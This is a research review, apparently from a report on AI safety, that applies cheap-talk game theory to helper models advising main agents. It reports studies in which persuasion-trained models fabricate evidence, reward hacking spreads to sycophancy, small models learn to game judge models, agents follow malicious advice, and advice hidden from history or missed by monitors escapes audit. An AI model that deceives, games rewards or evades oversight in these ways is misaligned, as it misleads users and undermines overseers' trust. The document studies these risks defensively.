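All of these receivers except the students discount advice correctly. Now suppose that a fraction q of buyers take the surveyor's figure literally, the rest are wary, and the surveyor can't tell them apart. The surveyor has the original bias b of £4,000 and losses are still squared, but there are no limits on what repairs can cost. In one equilibrium, the surveyor adds b/q to every figure.

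Wary buyers subtract b/q and set aside the exact cost, which is b less than the surveyor wants. Credulous buyers set aside b/q − b more than the surveyor wants. Weighted by the share of buyers who make it, each error comes to (1 − q)b, so the surveyor gains nothing by raising or lowering the figure. If one buyer in ten is credulous, the surveyor exaggerates by £40,000. The wary buyers learn the truth, which they could not do in the Crawford–Sobel model, and the credulous ones overspend by ten times as much as the surveyor wanted. Credulous buyers fare worse when they are rarer, because the surveyor then chooses its exaggeration mainly to influence wary buyers.

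Credulity acts here as a cost of lying, because a large exaggeration moves credulous buyers further than the surveyor wants. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies such costs in general. They may come from audits and penalties, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. If the surveyor's cost of lying is k times the square of the exaggeration, the exaggeration approaches b/k as the true repair cost rises. This limit is £4,000 when k = 1 and £40,000 when k = 0.1, and a wary buyer can subtract the exaggeration in either case.

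In Kartik's model, the state has a maximum, which limits how far claims can be inflated. Surveyors who find low costs reveal them exactly, while those who find high costs cluster at the highest claims, where the buyer cannot tell them apart. As the cost of lying rises, fewer surveyors cluster there and reports approach the truth. When that cost is close to zero, more of them do, and claims become extremely inflated. A small cost of lying therefore improves on cheap talk mainly at the low end of the scale, where the sender has the least reason to mislead.

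A fixed penalty may also fail where the buyer most needs it. If an audit catches one false report in ten and the fine is £50,000, the expected penalty is £5,000. This deters a surveyor whom the seller pays £2,000 per bad house, but not one who gets £20,000 for a single large sale.

### Several advisers

A second opinion seems the obvious remedy. How much it helps depends on how the two advisers' interests are related.

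*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that when a decision has more than one dimension, a receiver can generally learn everything two biased advisers know, however large their biases. Suppose a house buyer must budget separately for roof repairs and damp treatment. One surveyor has a stake in a roofing firm and the other in a damp-proofing firm. The first will exaggerate the roof costs but has no reason to misstate the damp costs, and the reverse is true of the second. The buyer can therefore get honest answers by asking each surveyor only about the other's trade. If a surveyor's bias affects both budgets, the buyer can instead ask that surveyor about a combination of the two that the bias does not affect.

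The method fails if both surveyors have a stake in the same roofing firm, because then neither has a reason to be honest about the roof. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows that, with squared losses and simultaneous reports, the method works if the advisers' ideal points are linearly independent. With two advisers and two budgets, this condition holds when their biases don't lie along the same line, so opposite biases on one budget don't satisfy it.

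The receiver also has to know which way each adviser is biased. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, relax this requirement by assuming the receiver knows only a range of directions in which each adviser might be biased. They also limit which policies the receiver can choose. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) revisited full revelation for more general sets of possible states. In all this work, full revelation is a best case, and babbling is also an equilibrium.

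In the accept-or-reject example, a different kind of independence matters, which is whether the seller must capture each surveyor separately. A bad house is unanimously called "good" only if the seller has captured every surveyor. The largest loss worth risking is therefore 1/c times the gain, where c is the chance that all the surveyors are captured. With one surveyor who is honest with probability 0.9, the limit is 10 times the gain. Adding a second, equally honest surveyor whom the seller must capture separately raises it to 100. If one bribe to their shared employer captures both, the limit stays at 10. If there is a 5% chance that both are captured, it is 20.

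### Problems too complex to second-guess

In the Crawford–Sobel model, a buyer who learned the surveyor's preferred figure could subtract £4,000 to find their own preferred figure. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies a setting where that subtraction is impossible. The expert knows the outcome of every available action, while the receiver knows only the outcome of doing nothing and how outcomes generally vary across actions. Even if the receiver learns exactly what one action would produce, it can only guess what a slightly different one would do.

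The outcomes follow a Brownian motion, a random path that here drifts downwards at rate μ with variance σ² per unit of distance. The receiver wants an outcome of 0 and the expert wants b. Doing nothing gives an outcome above b, so both would prefer b to doing nothing.

The simplest strategy for the expert is to recommend the first action whose outcome is exactly b. The receiver then knows that it will miss its own ideal by b. Should it go a little further along the path? Going a distance d further moves the expected outcome towards 0 but adds uncertainty, so the expected loss is

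(b − |μ|d)² + σ²d

If b is at most σ²/(2|μ|), this is smallest at d = 0, so the receiver does best to follow the advice exactly. The receiver knows how biased the expert is, yet still chooses what the expert would have chosen with full authority. Similarly, a patient may suspect that a doctor prefers expensive treatments but not know which part of the recommended treatment could safely be left out.

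Aybas and Callander show that an expert can get its way even with a large bias by choosing a recommendation that also makes the alternatives look worse. They distinguish influence, which is how far the expert's information shapes the decision, from power, which is how far the outcome favours the expert. The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model has some influence but no power. An expert in a complex problem can have the maximum of both, but only if its recommendation doesn't reveal too much about the other options.

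This power can do only limited harm to the receiver, because the outcome misses the receiver's ideal by only b and, in the main model, is still better than doing nothing. A captured surveyor, by contrast, can harm the buyer right up to the buyer's rejection threshold.

### Where a biased adviser keeps its influence

A biased adviser has the least influence when the receiver has good reason to suspect it and a wrong decision would do many times more harm than a right one would do good. Its influence falls further if it loses something by lying, or if the receiver also hears from advisers with separate loyalties. It has the most influence when nearly all advisers are honest, when the receiver takes reports literally, or when the receiver trusts it on a large matter because it was honest on small ones. Knowing the bias is a good defence in a simple problem but may be useless in a complex one,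 where the receiver cannot work out what to do instead.

In an agent pipeline, the accept-or-reject rule suggests limiting the harm that the main model can do based only on a helper's advice. Even at 99% confidence that the helper is sound, that harm should not exceed 100 times the benefit of acting. Months of accurate routine summaries are weak grounds for raising the limit, because a compromised helper could produce them too. A second copy of the same helper also adds little protection against tampering or bad training, since both copies are likely to share the fault.

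## Language models as biased advisers in a cheap-talk game

Economic theory describes advisers who work out what serves them best, but a language model with a biased adviser's incentives may behave quite differently. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by giving language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game, in almost exactly the form economists use.

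In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the true state to six decimal places, the sender's bias b and the sender's goal, and asked for one short message without explanation. For each of five biases (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12), they used the same 200 states and three wordings of the task: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and one that stressed honesty. They began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. This main experiment produced about 24,000 messages, and follow-up tests brought the total to 39,569.

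The receiver was a statistical procedure, not a language model. It learned from the logged messages which states usually went with which messages, then chose the average state for each new message. It therefore had a record of the sender's earlier messages with the true states attached, which a main model normally lacks.

The researchers measured how much the messages conveyed by dividing the states into 20 equal bands and calculating how far the receiver's action narrowed down the band. The measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 when messages have no connection to the state and 1 when they always identify the band. At b = 0.12, for instance, the best equilibrium has two intervals, and a message naming one of them carries about 0.8 bits. Identifying one of 20 bands takes 4.3 bits, so this equilibrium scores 0.18.

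The models scored 0.82 at that bias, about 4.5 times the equilibrium figure. At b = 0.01 they scored 0.96, compared with 0.53 in equilibrium. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, but the decline was a little over half as steep as the theory predicts.

### Stating the truth plus the bias

The models usually stated the true figure plus their bias, or just the true figure when they had no bias. If repairs cost £40,000 and the surveyor wants the buyer to set aside £12,000 more, the message is 0.52, or £52,000. A receiver who knows the bias, b, can subtract it and recover the truth, which is why the messages scored so highly. Despite the study's title, the messages were informative but not honest, since £52,000 misstates the cost of repairs.

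If the receiver subtracts exactly b, the sender also does better with this strategy than in the two-interval equilibrium. At b = 0.12, the sender loses b², or 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 in the equilibrium. The strategy is not stable, because a sender that detected the subtraction would exaggerate more. But the models in the experiment sent isolated messages and got no feedback on the receiver's responses, so this escalation could not start.

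People exaggerate in much the same way. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reviews 25 years of laboratory games and describes senders who add an amount to the true state, and receivers who can learn more from this than equilibrium allows. Most of those games let senders choose only a number, which might have encouraged the exaggeration. Minozzi and Woon therefore had 74 subjects play with either numbers or free text. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted an action 40 or 80 points above it. Receivers would have missed the state by about 50 points on average if they had ignored every message. They missed it by 43.6 with numbers and 39.0 with free text, so free text did not make senders vaguer. Free text also raised earnings, mostly for senders.

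This is useful evidence because helpers usually report in prose, whereas the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* sent mostly bare numbers. A receiver can correct a report of 0.52 by subtracting 0.12, but can't correct a phrase like "a few minor issues" in a comparable way.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

The researchers also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium when given a hint. They told each model that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did. At b = 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, close to the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51.

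A model could get this right by calculating the intervals or recalling a standard formula from its training data. As a partial check, the researchers gave the models an interval count that was two too high and impossible in any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction and named the correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success may have come from fitting intervals to whatever number the prompt supplied.

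Playing the equilibrium did not benefit the models. Telling a model the correct count raised its own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The statistical receiver had already learned to correct for the exaggeration, so vaguer messages only made its estimates worse, which hurt both sides. The models' preference for informative messages was therefore also in their own interest. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not show what the same models would do if vagueness benefited them.

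An error in the analysis initially hid the difference between the reasoning models and the others. The researchers had chosen their decoder, the procedure that turns a message into a receiver's action, before collecting any data. It worked for plain numbers but not for messages that named intervals, which led to a confident but false classification of the models. The researchers found the error by scoring the text of the messages directly, then built a decoder that could handle intervals.

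They also found a fault in the procedure for counting intervals. It compared the error that each extra interval removed with a fixed penalty of 5.3. The total error available to remove was only about 17, so the procedure could never report more than two intervals, even for a sender that used seven perfectly.

In a separate test, a decoder that compared only the general meaning of messages rated the same data as close to babbling, because it could not recover a number's value from its digits. A similar monitor placed between a helper and a main model would probably miss an inflated figure.

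### Taking the number at face value

Now suppose the buyer believes every figure and sets aside £52,000 for a £40,000 repair. As in Ottaviani's comparison, this credulous buyer has a smaller expected loss than a wary buyer in the best equilibrium. The credulous buyer's expected loss is b², or 0.0144 (slightly less if no action can exceed 1), and the wary buyer's is 0.0352. These losses correspond to typical errors of £12,000 and £18,800.

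But the wary buyer's errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, while the credulous buyer's errors add up. Over 100 houses, the credulous buyer overspends by £1.2 million. The wary buyer's total is typically wrong by about £188,000, and is equally likely to be too low or too high. Measured by squared error in the total, believing the surveyor is the worse policy from the third house onward. An agent that approves thousands of invoices would reach that point almost immediately.

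A receiver that knows the bias can avoid both kinds of loss by subtracting 0.12 to recover the truth. If the bias is hidden, the receiver can't tell whether a figure of 0.52 came from an unbiased helper that found 0.52 or a biased one that found 0.40. Suppose nine helpers in ten are unbiased and the tenth adds 0.12. Away from the ends of the scale, the receiver does best by subtracting the average bias, 0.012. The biased helper still raises the action by 0.108, nine-tenths of its bias.

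Even this assumes that the receiver allows for the sender's bias. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which people often trusted messages too much even when they knew the sender's incentives.

If a helper adds the same bias to every report, checking one report against its source reveals the full bias. Averaging past reports can also expose it. If the true states average 0.5, a helper whose figures average 0.62 will usually stand out after about two dozen reports, but detecting a bias of 0.01 would take more than 3,000. A main model that starts each task afresh has no past reports to use, so the developer would have to average them from logs.

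### When the receiver can check some claims

A main model can often check a helper's sources, but every check takes tokens and time. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game around this trade-off and had language models play both sides. The sender is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It can make a claim about any of them, though each claim reduces its payoff, and it adds a short statement in prose. Only half of the facts are checkable, and the receiver has a limit of two to eight checks, each of which reduces its payoff. Some checks are unreliable. The receiver then estimates every fact's score.

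For some facts, the sender earns more when the estimate is accurate, and for others when it is high. If a fully reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender earns nothing from persuasion in that game. Both sides know these rules and each other's incentives.

With Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, the researchers compared this mixed game with two alternatives. When claims were free and uncheckable, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. The receiver's estimates were the least accurate, and it disbelieved more claims, including more of the true ones. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, false claims largely disappeared and estimates were the most accurate, but the sender began to leave out unfavourable facts. Accuracy in the mixed game fell between the two. Requiring helpers to cite a checkable source for every statement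 might similarly lead them to omit facts instead of inventing them. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the version with free claims removed both the checks and the cost of making claims, so it can't show how much the checks alone achieved.

The sender's behaviour in that version seems to conflict with *Truthful AI Advisors*, where cheap-talk messages were highly informative. The incentives explain much of the difference. A Crawford–Sobel sender with b = 0.12 gets its highest payoff when the action is slightly above the truth, so its preferred action still depends on the truth. The sender in *Verification Required* does best when some estimates are as high as possible, whatever the truth is, and theory predicts that a cheap-talk claim about any one of those facts will be uninformative. Its prompt also instructed it to be persuasive.

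### Good senders and good receivers

Mahmud and colleagues ran a tournament in which five models played every combination of sender and receiver. They concluded that skill in the two roles is "largely inverse". These ratings for the game with 24 facts come from head-to-head comparisons, and higher is better.

| Model | Rating as sender | Rating as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of its checks |
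|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.68 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The pattern holds for the first four models, all of which reason before answering. But with only four models, rankings at least this opposed would arise by chance one time in six. GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles, and including it brings the rank correlation close to zero.

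The five receivers were almost equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checking. GPT-4.1-mini was the worst receiver because it paid for so many checks, not because senders fooled it more often, so the result is weak evidence that persuasive models are gullible. A developer whose agent handles large payments might reasonably accept the extra cost of checking.

Better guidance can reduce that cost. Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok statistics on which claims the tournament's best receivers had checked, along with a spending cap. In the game with 24 facts, Grok's checking costs fell by about 19% and its average payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

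Lying raised senders' scores surprisingly little. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.46 across the two versions of the game while making essentially no false claims, and the best senders averaged 0.52. Kimi lied about checkable facts as heavily in the larger game as in the smaller one, but receivers caught it more often in the larger game.

### Senders trained to win

Neither study trained a sender to influence its receiver, and training could change the habit of stating the truth plus the bias. In simulations reported in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), two simple learning algorithms played the Crawford–Sobel game against each other for up to ten million rounds. They settled into equilibrium play, and at most biases their messages were as informative as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. In the study by Calvano and colleagues,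 the receiver always knew the sender's current strategy, and the reports instead kept inflating without settling. What a trained sender learns therefore seems to depend on how well the receiver tracks changes in its strategy. But both kinds of sender started without a language, so they had no habit of stating the true number to unlearn.

Training language models for influence has led them to invent more evidence. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical London trials, with a small model as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. For the smallest prosecutor, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points when the juror's initial probability was 10%.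 Prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per game before training and more than six afterwards.

Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Training also made the prosecutors worse at recognising invented evidence when the researchers asked them about it directly, so asking such a helper to confirm its own report would be a poor safeguard. Of the remedies Wei and colleagues tried, combining guidance on acceptable arguments with a penalty for unacceptable ones worked best.

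Skill at persuasion can carry over to new receivers. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained against one receiver also became better at persuading two others, although frontier models remained more persuasive. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), small models trained against a wide variety of simulated receivers outperformed GPT-5-mini.

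### Hidden biases

Neither *Truthful AI Advisors* nor *Verification Required* hid the sender's incentives from a language-model receiver. *Truthful AI Advisors* used a statistical receiver that could learn the sender's bias from past messages, and the rules in *Verification Required* disclosed the bias. Mahmud and colleagues also excluded messages resembling prompt injections, though a compromised helper could send them.

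People also exaggerated when their incentives were hidden. In a laboratory game in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences advised the same receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, more so as the game went on, and communication broke down. Having a second adviser did not prevent this, even though the receiver could compare the two messages.

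## Small models trained to steer frontier models

Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors to win an argument. Other researchers have trained small models to give useful advice, and their results are the best public measure of how far advice alone can change a frontier model's behavior. The main source is *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026).

Companies sell access to their strongest models but usually don't let customers change the weights, so customers can influence only the text the models read. Asawa and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller model to write some of that text.

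### Rewarding one model for another's results

The adviser is an open model with seven or eight billion parameters. It reads each task and writes a short piece of advice. The main model, whose weights stay frozen, reads the task and the advice and produces an answer. A scoring rule grades the answer, and the grade is the adviser's reward. The adviser tries several pieces of advice for each task, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

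In one test, the main model had to write reviews for named people, each of whom preferred a certain length. Neither model was told the preferences. The reward was

1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

One user, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. Before training, the adviser recommended 500 to 600 words, citing Matei's supposed love of detailed analysis. A 550-word review would score 0.02. After training, the adviser recommended eight to ten words, and a nine-word review would score 0.91.

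In 2023, *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* used a small model to write a hint for each input to a larger model, such as keywords that a summary should include. Trained on only 80 dialogues, the small model wrote hints that improved ChatGPT's performance on a dialogue task by 41.4% in relative terms. *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to longer tasks, using a small controller to break each task into steps and prompt the larger model through them.

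For harder problems, Asawa and colleagues used a variant in which the main model first attempts the task alone. The adviser comments on the attempt, and the main model revises its answer. The adviser therefore checks a solution instead of proposing one. The researchers also meant this variant to protect the main model from harmful advice, since the main model starts from its own answer. The variant requires a second call to the main model for every task.

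### How much the advice changed

These results come from the latest version of the paper. In every row except the second, the adviser advised a model it had not trained with.

| Task and measure | Trained with | Main model | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Software fixes, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 |
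| Software fixes, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Software fixes, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length, reward out of 1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 |

The tax task gives the model a person's finances and the full filing instructions, and only the exact amount counts as correct. Published figures for the gain from advice vary. The October 2025 version of *How to Train Your Advisor*, which tested GPT-4.1 mini, reported a rise from 56% to 64% in its text but to 72% in its table, a difference of two problems on a 25-problem test. The paper's conference abstract gives a 71% improvement for GPT-5, possible only if GPT-5 scored 58% or less without advice. The relative gain for GPT-5.2 is smaller, at 27%, probably in part because the newer model had less room to improve.

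The same abstract reports that Gemini 3 Pro took 24.6% fewer steps on software tasks, but the paper's counts show a 17% reduction for that model. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the adviser trained with. All the software problems came from a single code library, so even the smaller figure may not hold for other projects.

On tasks that depend on user preferences, GPT-5 earned 85–100% of the possible reward with a trained adviser, and 40–60% with tools that search for one fixed prompt to cover every case. In the paper's first version, GPT-4o mini earned 94–100% with an adviser. Asawa and colleagues also tested a fixed prompt that listed the preferences of all 100 users. It raised the average reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while the adviser raised it to 0.85.

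They also compared advice with retraining the main model, using an open model whose weights they could change. Retraining worked better, but on a translation task at least, controlling only the advice from a smaller model achieved most of the same gain.

Some of this influence came from the experimental setup. In the review test, the main model had instructions to follow the adviser's guidance, so its compliance is unsurprising. When Asawa and colleagues instead let the main model decide when to ask for advice, as Anthropic's advisor tool does, the model rarely asked. The results therefore show that advice can influence a main model when a builder supplies it, but not that frontier models seek out advice or defer to it unprompted.

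### Other trained advisers

A more recent paper, *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), tested small advisers for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training the advisers on rewards alone raised each model's accuracy by about four percentage points on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of multi-step tool use.

Agrawal and colleagues then changed which steps the training focused on. After a failed task, a reviewing model can often suggest better advice for many of the steps, but the main model would have handled some of those steps correctly anyway. The researchers therefore had the adviser estimate how likely the main model's recorded response was with and without the original advice. They concentrated training on the steps where the two estimates differed most, along with some where the adviser had wrongly stayed silent. This raised the total gain to 10.0 points for Gemini and 8.2 for Claude.

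The gain depended heavily on what the main model was missing:

| Type of BFCL-v3 task | Gain for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| A needed tool is missing | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |
| Needed information is missing | 11.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Long context | 14.6 points | 7.5 points |

The same pattern appears in the first version of *How to Train Your Advisor*. Advice raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems only from 62% to 65%. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, advice raised the model's score from 28.1 to 43.7 out of 100. A main model that has delegated its reading is usually closer to the translation case.

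On these harder tasks, the adviser often solved the whole problem in its message, and the main model repeated the solution or edited it lightly. Asawa and colleagues call this "over-advising" and don't regard it as a fault in itself, since the combined system scores better. But it is a serious security concern, because the stronger model then does little to check the weaker one.

An adviser can also write advice that is reused across tasks. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter adviser to study ten of the main model's attempts and write a single prompt for all future tasks of that kind. On a set of puzzles, its prompts raised the main model's accuracy to 51.6%, compared with 44.8% for prompts written by GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a planning test, Claude Opus 5 wrote clearly better prompts than the small adviser. A reusable prompt is easier to secure in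 one respect, because a developer can read it before using it, whereas nobody is likely to read thousands of separate pieces of advice. The drawback is that a mistake in the prompt affects every task it is used for.

Advice from a separate model can also be harder to audit. Agrawal and colleagues built a system that puts each piece of advice into a temporary request and does not keep it in the main model's history. Someone who later read only that history would see what the main model did but not the advice that prompted it.

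Gains are smaller where the main agent is already specialised. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter adviser, whose advice drew on fixed vocabularies, to help Samaya AI's financial research agent. The agent's score rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. That is slightly above the 56.0% it reached in high-effort mode, and each query cost 37% less.

### Advice that transfers, and advice that hurts

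Training an adviser against a frontier model is expensive, so being able to train it with one model and use it with another has commercial value. Asawa and colleagues estimate that one training run with 400 examples took about 64,000 calls to the main model, costing around $10 with a cheap model. Their adviser could then work with a more expensive model, even one from another company. Agrawal and colleagues also found that advisers transferred between Gemini and Claude, although advisers trained for the model in use did better.

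The helper's advice transfers between models because it is in ordinary language that any capable model can act on. A bad habit the helper learned while training with a cheap model could presumably transfer for the same reason, but these studies measured only the transfer of helpful advice.

Asawa and colleagues describe their system as robust because the main model's accuracy did not fall when an adviser trained on review lengths advised it on mathematics and other unrelated tasks. But advice about review length is easier to ignore on a mathematics problem than poor advice about the problem itself. On the tax problems, an adviser that had not yet been trained cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%.

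Advice that was not meant to mislead also hurt stronger models, though less than weaker ones. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, advice from untrained advisers lowered Gemini's accuracy on BFCL-v3 from 57.8% to 56.1% and Claude's from 54.9% to 54.2%. The losses were larger on some unfamiliar tasks, such as simulated airline customer service, where Claude fell from 87.3% to 77.3%. Strong advisers can also do damage. When Gemini 3.7 Flash advised a second copy of itself on telecom support, the second copy's success rate dropped by 7.9 points.

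### What the reward teaches

In all this work the rewards were for benign outcomes, such as correct tax bills, working software and reviews of the right length. But the rewards that Asawa and colleagues used depended only on what the main model did after reading the advice, so a false statement that improved the result would have earned as much reward as a true one.

A sensible reward can also differ slightly from what the user wants. In the software test, an unsolved problem earned nothing. A solved one earned between 0.5 and 1, depending on how few of the 40 permitted steps it took:

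Reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

Suppose careful advice leads to a correct fix 90% of the time, earning a reward of 0.75 after 20 steps, while hasty advice does so 80% of the time, earning 0.9 after eight. The average reward is then 0.675 for careful advice (0.9 × 0.75) and 0.72 for hasty advice (0.8 × 0.9). Training would favour the hasty advice, even if the user would gladly wait for the more reliable fix. This is a small, unintended bias in the Crawford–Sobel sense. A developer who measured only the reward would count the hasty adviser as an improvement. The bias was not visible in the experiment, where GPT-5 solved 79.6% of the problems with advice and 78.4% without.

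Larger gaps between the reward and the user's goal have produced worse behaviour. The closest case to a trained adviser is *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Alazraki, Tan and colleagues rewarded small models for the scores that a judge model gave to a larger model's answers. The scores rose, including with unfamiliar models, while accuracy and human ratings did not. They designed this as an attack on automated grading, but the same gap could open by accident wherever a developer uses a judge model's score as the reward.

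A flaw in the judge doesn't always lead to bad training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a trick only if the model happens to try it and the judge happens to reward it. Developers therefore can't predict from tests of the judge alone which of its flaws a helper will learn to exploit.

The persuasion experiments show what can happen when a model is rewarded for changing another model's beliefs. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, the reward depended on how far the receiver moved towards the target position, whether or not that position was true. Wei and colleagues found that the smaller of their two main prosecutor models invented more evidence when the juror was harder to convince. After training, it used false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one. Making the main model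 more sceptical may therefore not help if the helper trains against it, because the helper may learn to invent more. Models trained only on criminal trials also invented more facts when selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

This kind of spread has also appeared outside persuasion. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model that had learned to exploit a flawed reward on coding tasks became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training had not rewarded sycophancy. A helper with a fault in one kind of report might therefore have related faults in other kinds that its developer didn't think to test.

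No public study appears to show an ordinary helper, trained on an accidentally faulty reward, leading a frontier agent to do real damage. That risk is an inference from separate findings that trained advice can substantially change what a frontier model does and that faulty rewards can teach models to mislead. The weak point in the inference is the assumption that a frontier model would follow harmful advice as readily as benign advice, which pushes it towards something it is already trying to do. A frontier model has no reason to resist advice about how long a review should be, but it might well reject advice to delete a customer's files. It is less likely to resist advice that is only slightly wrong, such as a recommendation to skip one more test.

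## Malicious and helpful advisers in realistic agent tasks

The current version of *Under the Influence*, revised in October 2026, reports a test of whether frontier models follow harmful advice as readily as helpful advice. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to give either helpful or malicious advice in short messages to six other models as they worked on three kinds of agent task. Without advice, the models succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91.1%, a gain of 19.9 percentage points, while malicious advice cut it to 30.6%, a fall of 40.6 points.

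The researchers tested vigilance, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice. A model that ignores every adviser is safe from bad advice but isn't vigilant, because it doesn't use good advice either.

### The tasks and the adviser

In the web task, the agent looks for a safe download of a video game demo by following links. It fails if it installs a virus or runs out of moves. The researchers built the pages from real scams and viruses. In the shopping task, the agent compares marketplace listings for goods such as cars and tablets and picks the best deal. In the code task, it chooses which of four proposed changes to merge into a program, and the wrong choices are unsafe.

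The adviser wrote one or two sentences for each decision. The researchers told it which option was right or, for malicious shopping advice, which wrong option to promote, so it didn't have to work out the answer. The researchers told the agent only that it would see what "another player" recommended. The agent could read the listings and the code itself and was free to ignore the recommendation.

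| Task | Items | No advice | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online shopping | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code changes | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Malicious advice lowered scores by 50 points in web navigation, 46 in shopping and 26 in code. In shopping, agents given malicious advice did slightly worse than the 25% expected from picking one of the four deals at random. The overall averages give each task equal weight, although web navigation has only four items. Weighting every item equally gives a fall of 38 points with malicious advice and a gain of 24 with helpful advice, so the choice of weighting makes little difference.

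All six models lost a lot:

| Model | No advice | Change with malicious advice | Change with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | −48 points | +27 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | −46 points | +19 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | −43 points | +28 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | −42 points | +3 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | −37 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | −28 points | +26 points |

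The differences between models are less reliable than the overall fall. Opus dropped from 75% to zero in web navigation but only from 70% to 60% in code, and the web navigation test had only four items, so the drop there was three items. Opus also gained almost nothing from helpful advice. General suspicion can't explain that, since it followed so much of the malicious advice.

### Recognising a bad move and making it anyway

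The researchers then asked the same models to rate proposed actions on a scale from −1 (leads to failure) to +1 (leads to success). Actions that the malicious adviser promoted averaged −0.47, and those that the helpful adviser promoted averaged +0.54. The difference was statistically significant for every model and every task. The agents could tell that the bad actions were bad when asked to rate them, but they often took those actions on the adviser's recommendation when nobody asked for a rating.

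The researchers attribute this to naive trust, which they suggest may come from training that rewards models for satisfying users. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out two other explanations. The models rated an action, not the persuasive message that came with it, so the message may have changed their judgement instead of bypassing it. The researchers also told the agents to answer with only a single letter or number, which may have discouraged them from evaluating the options at all.

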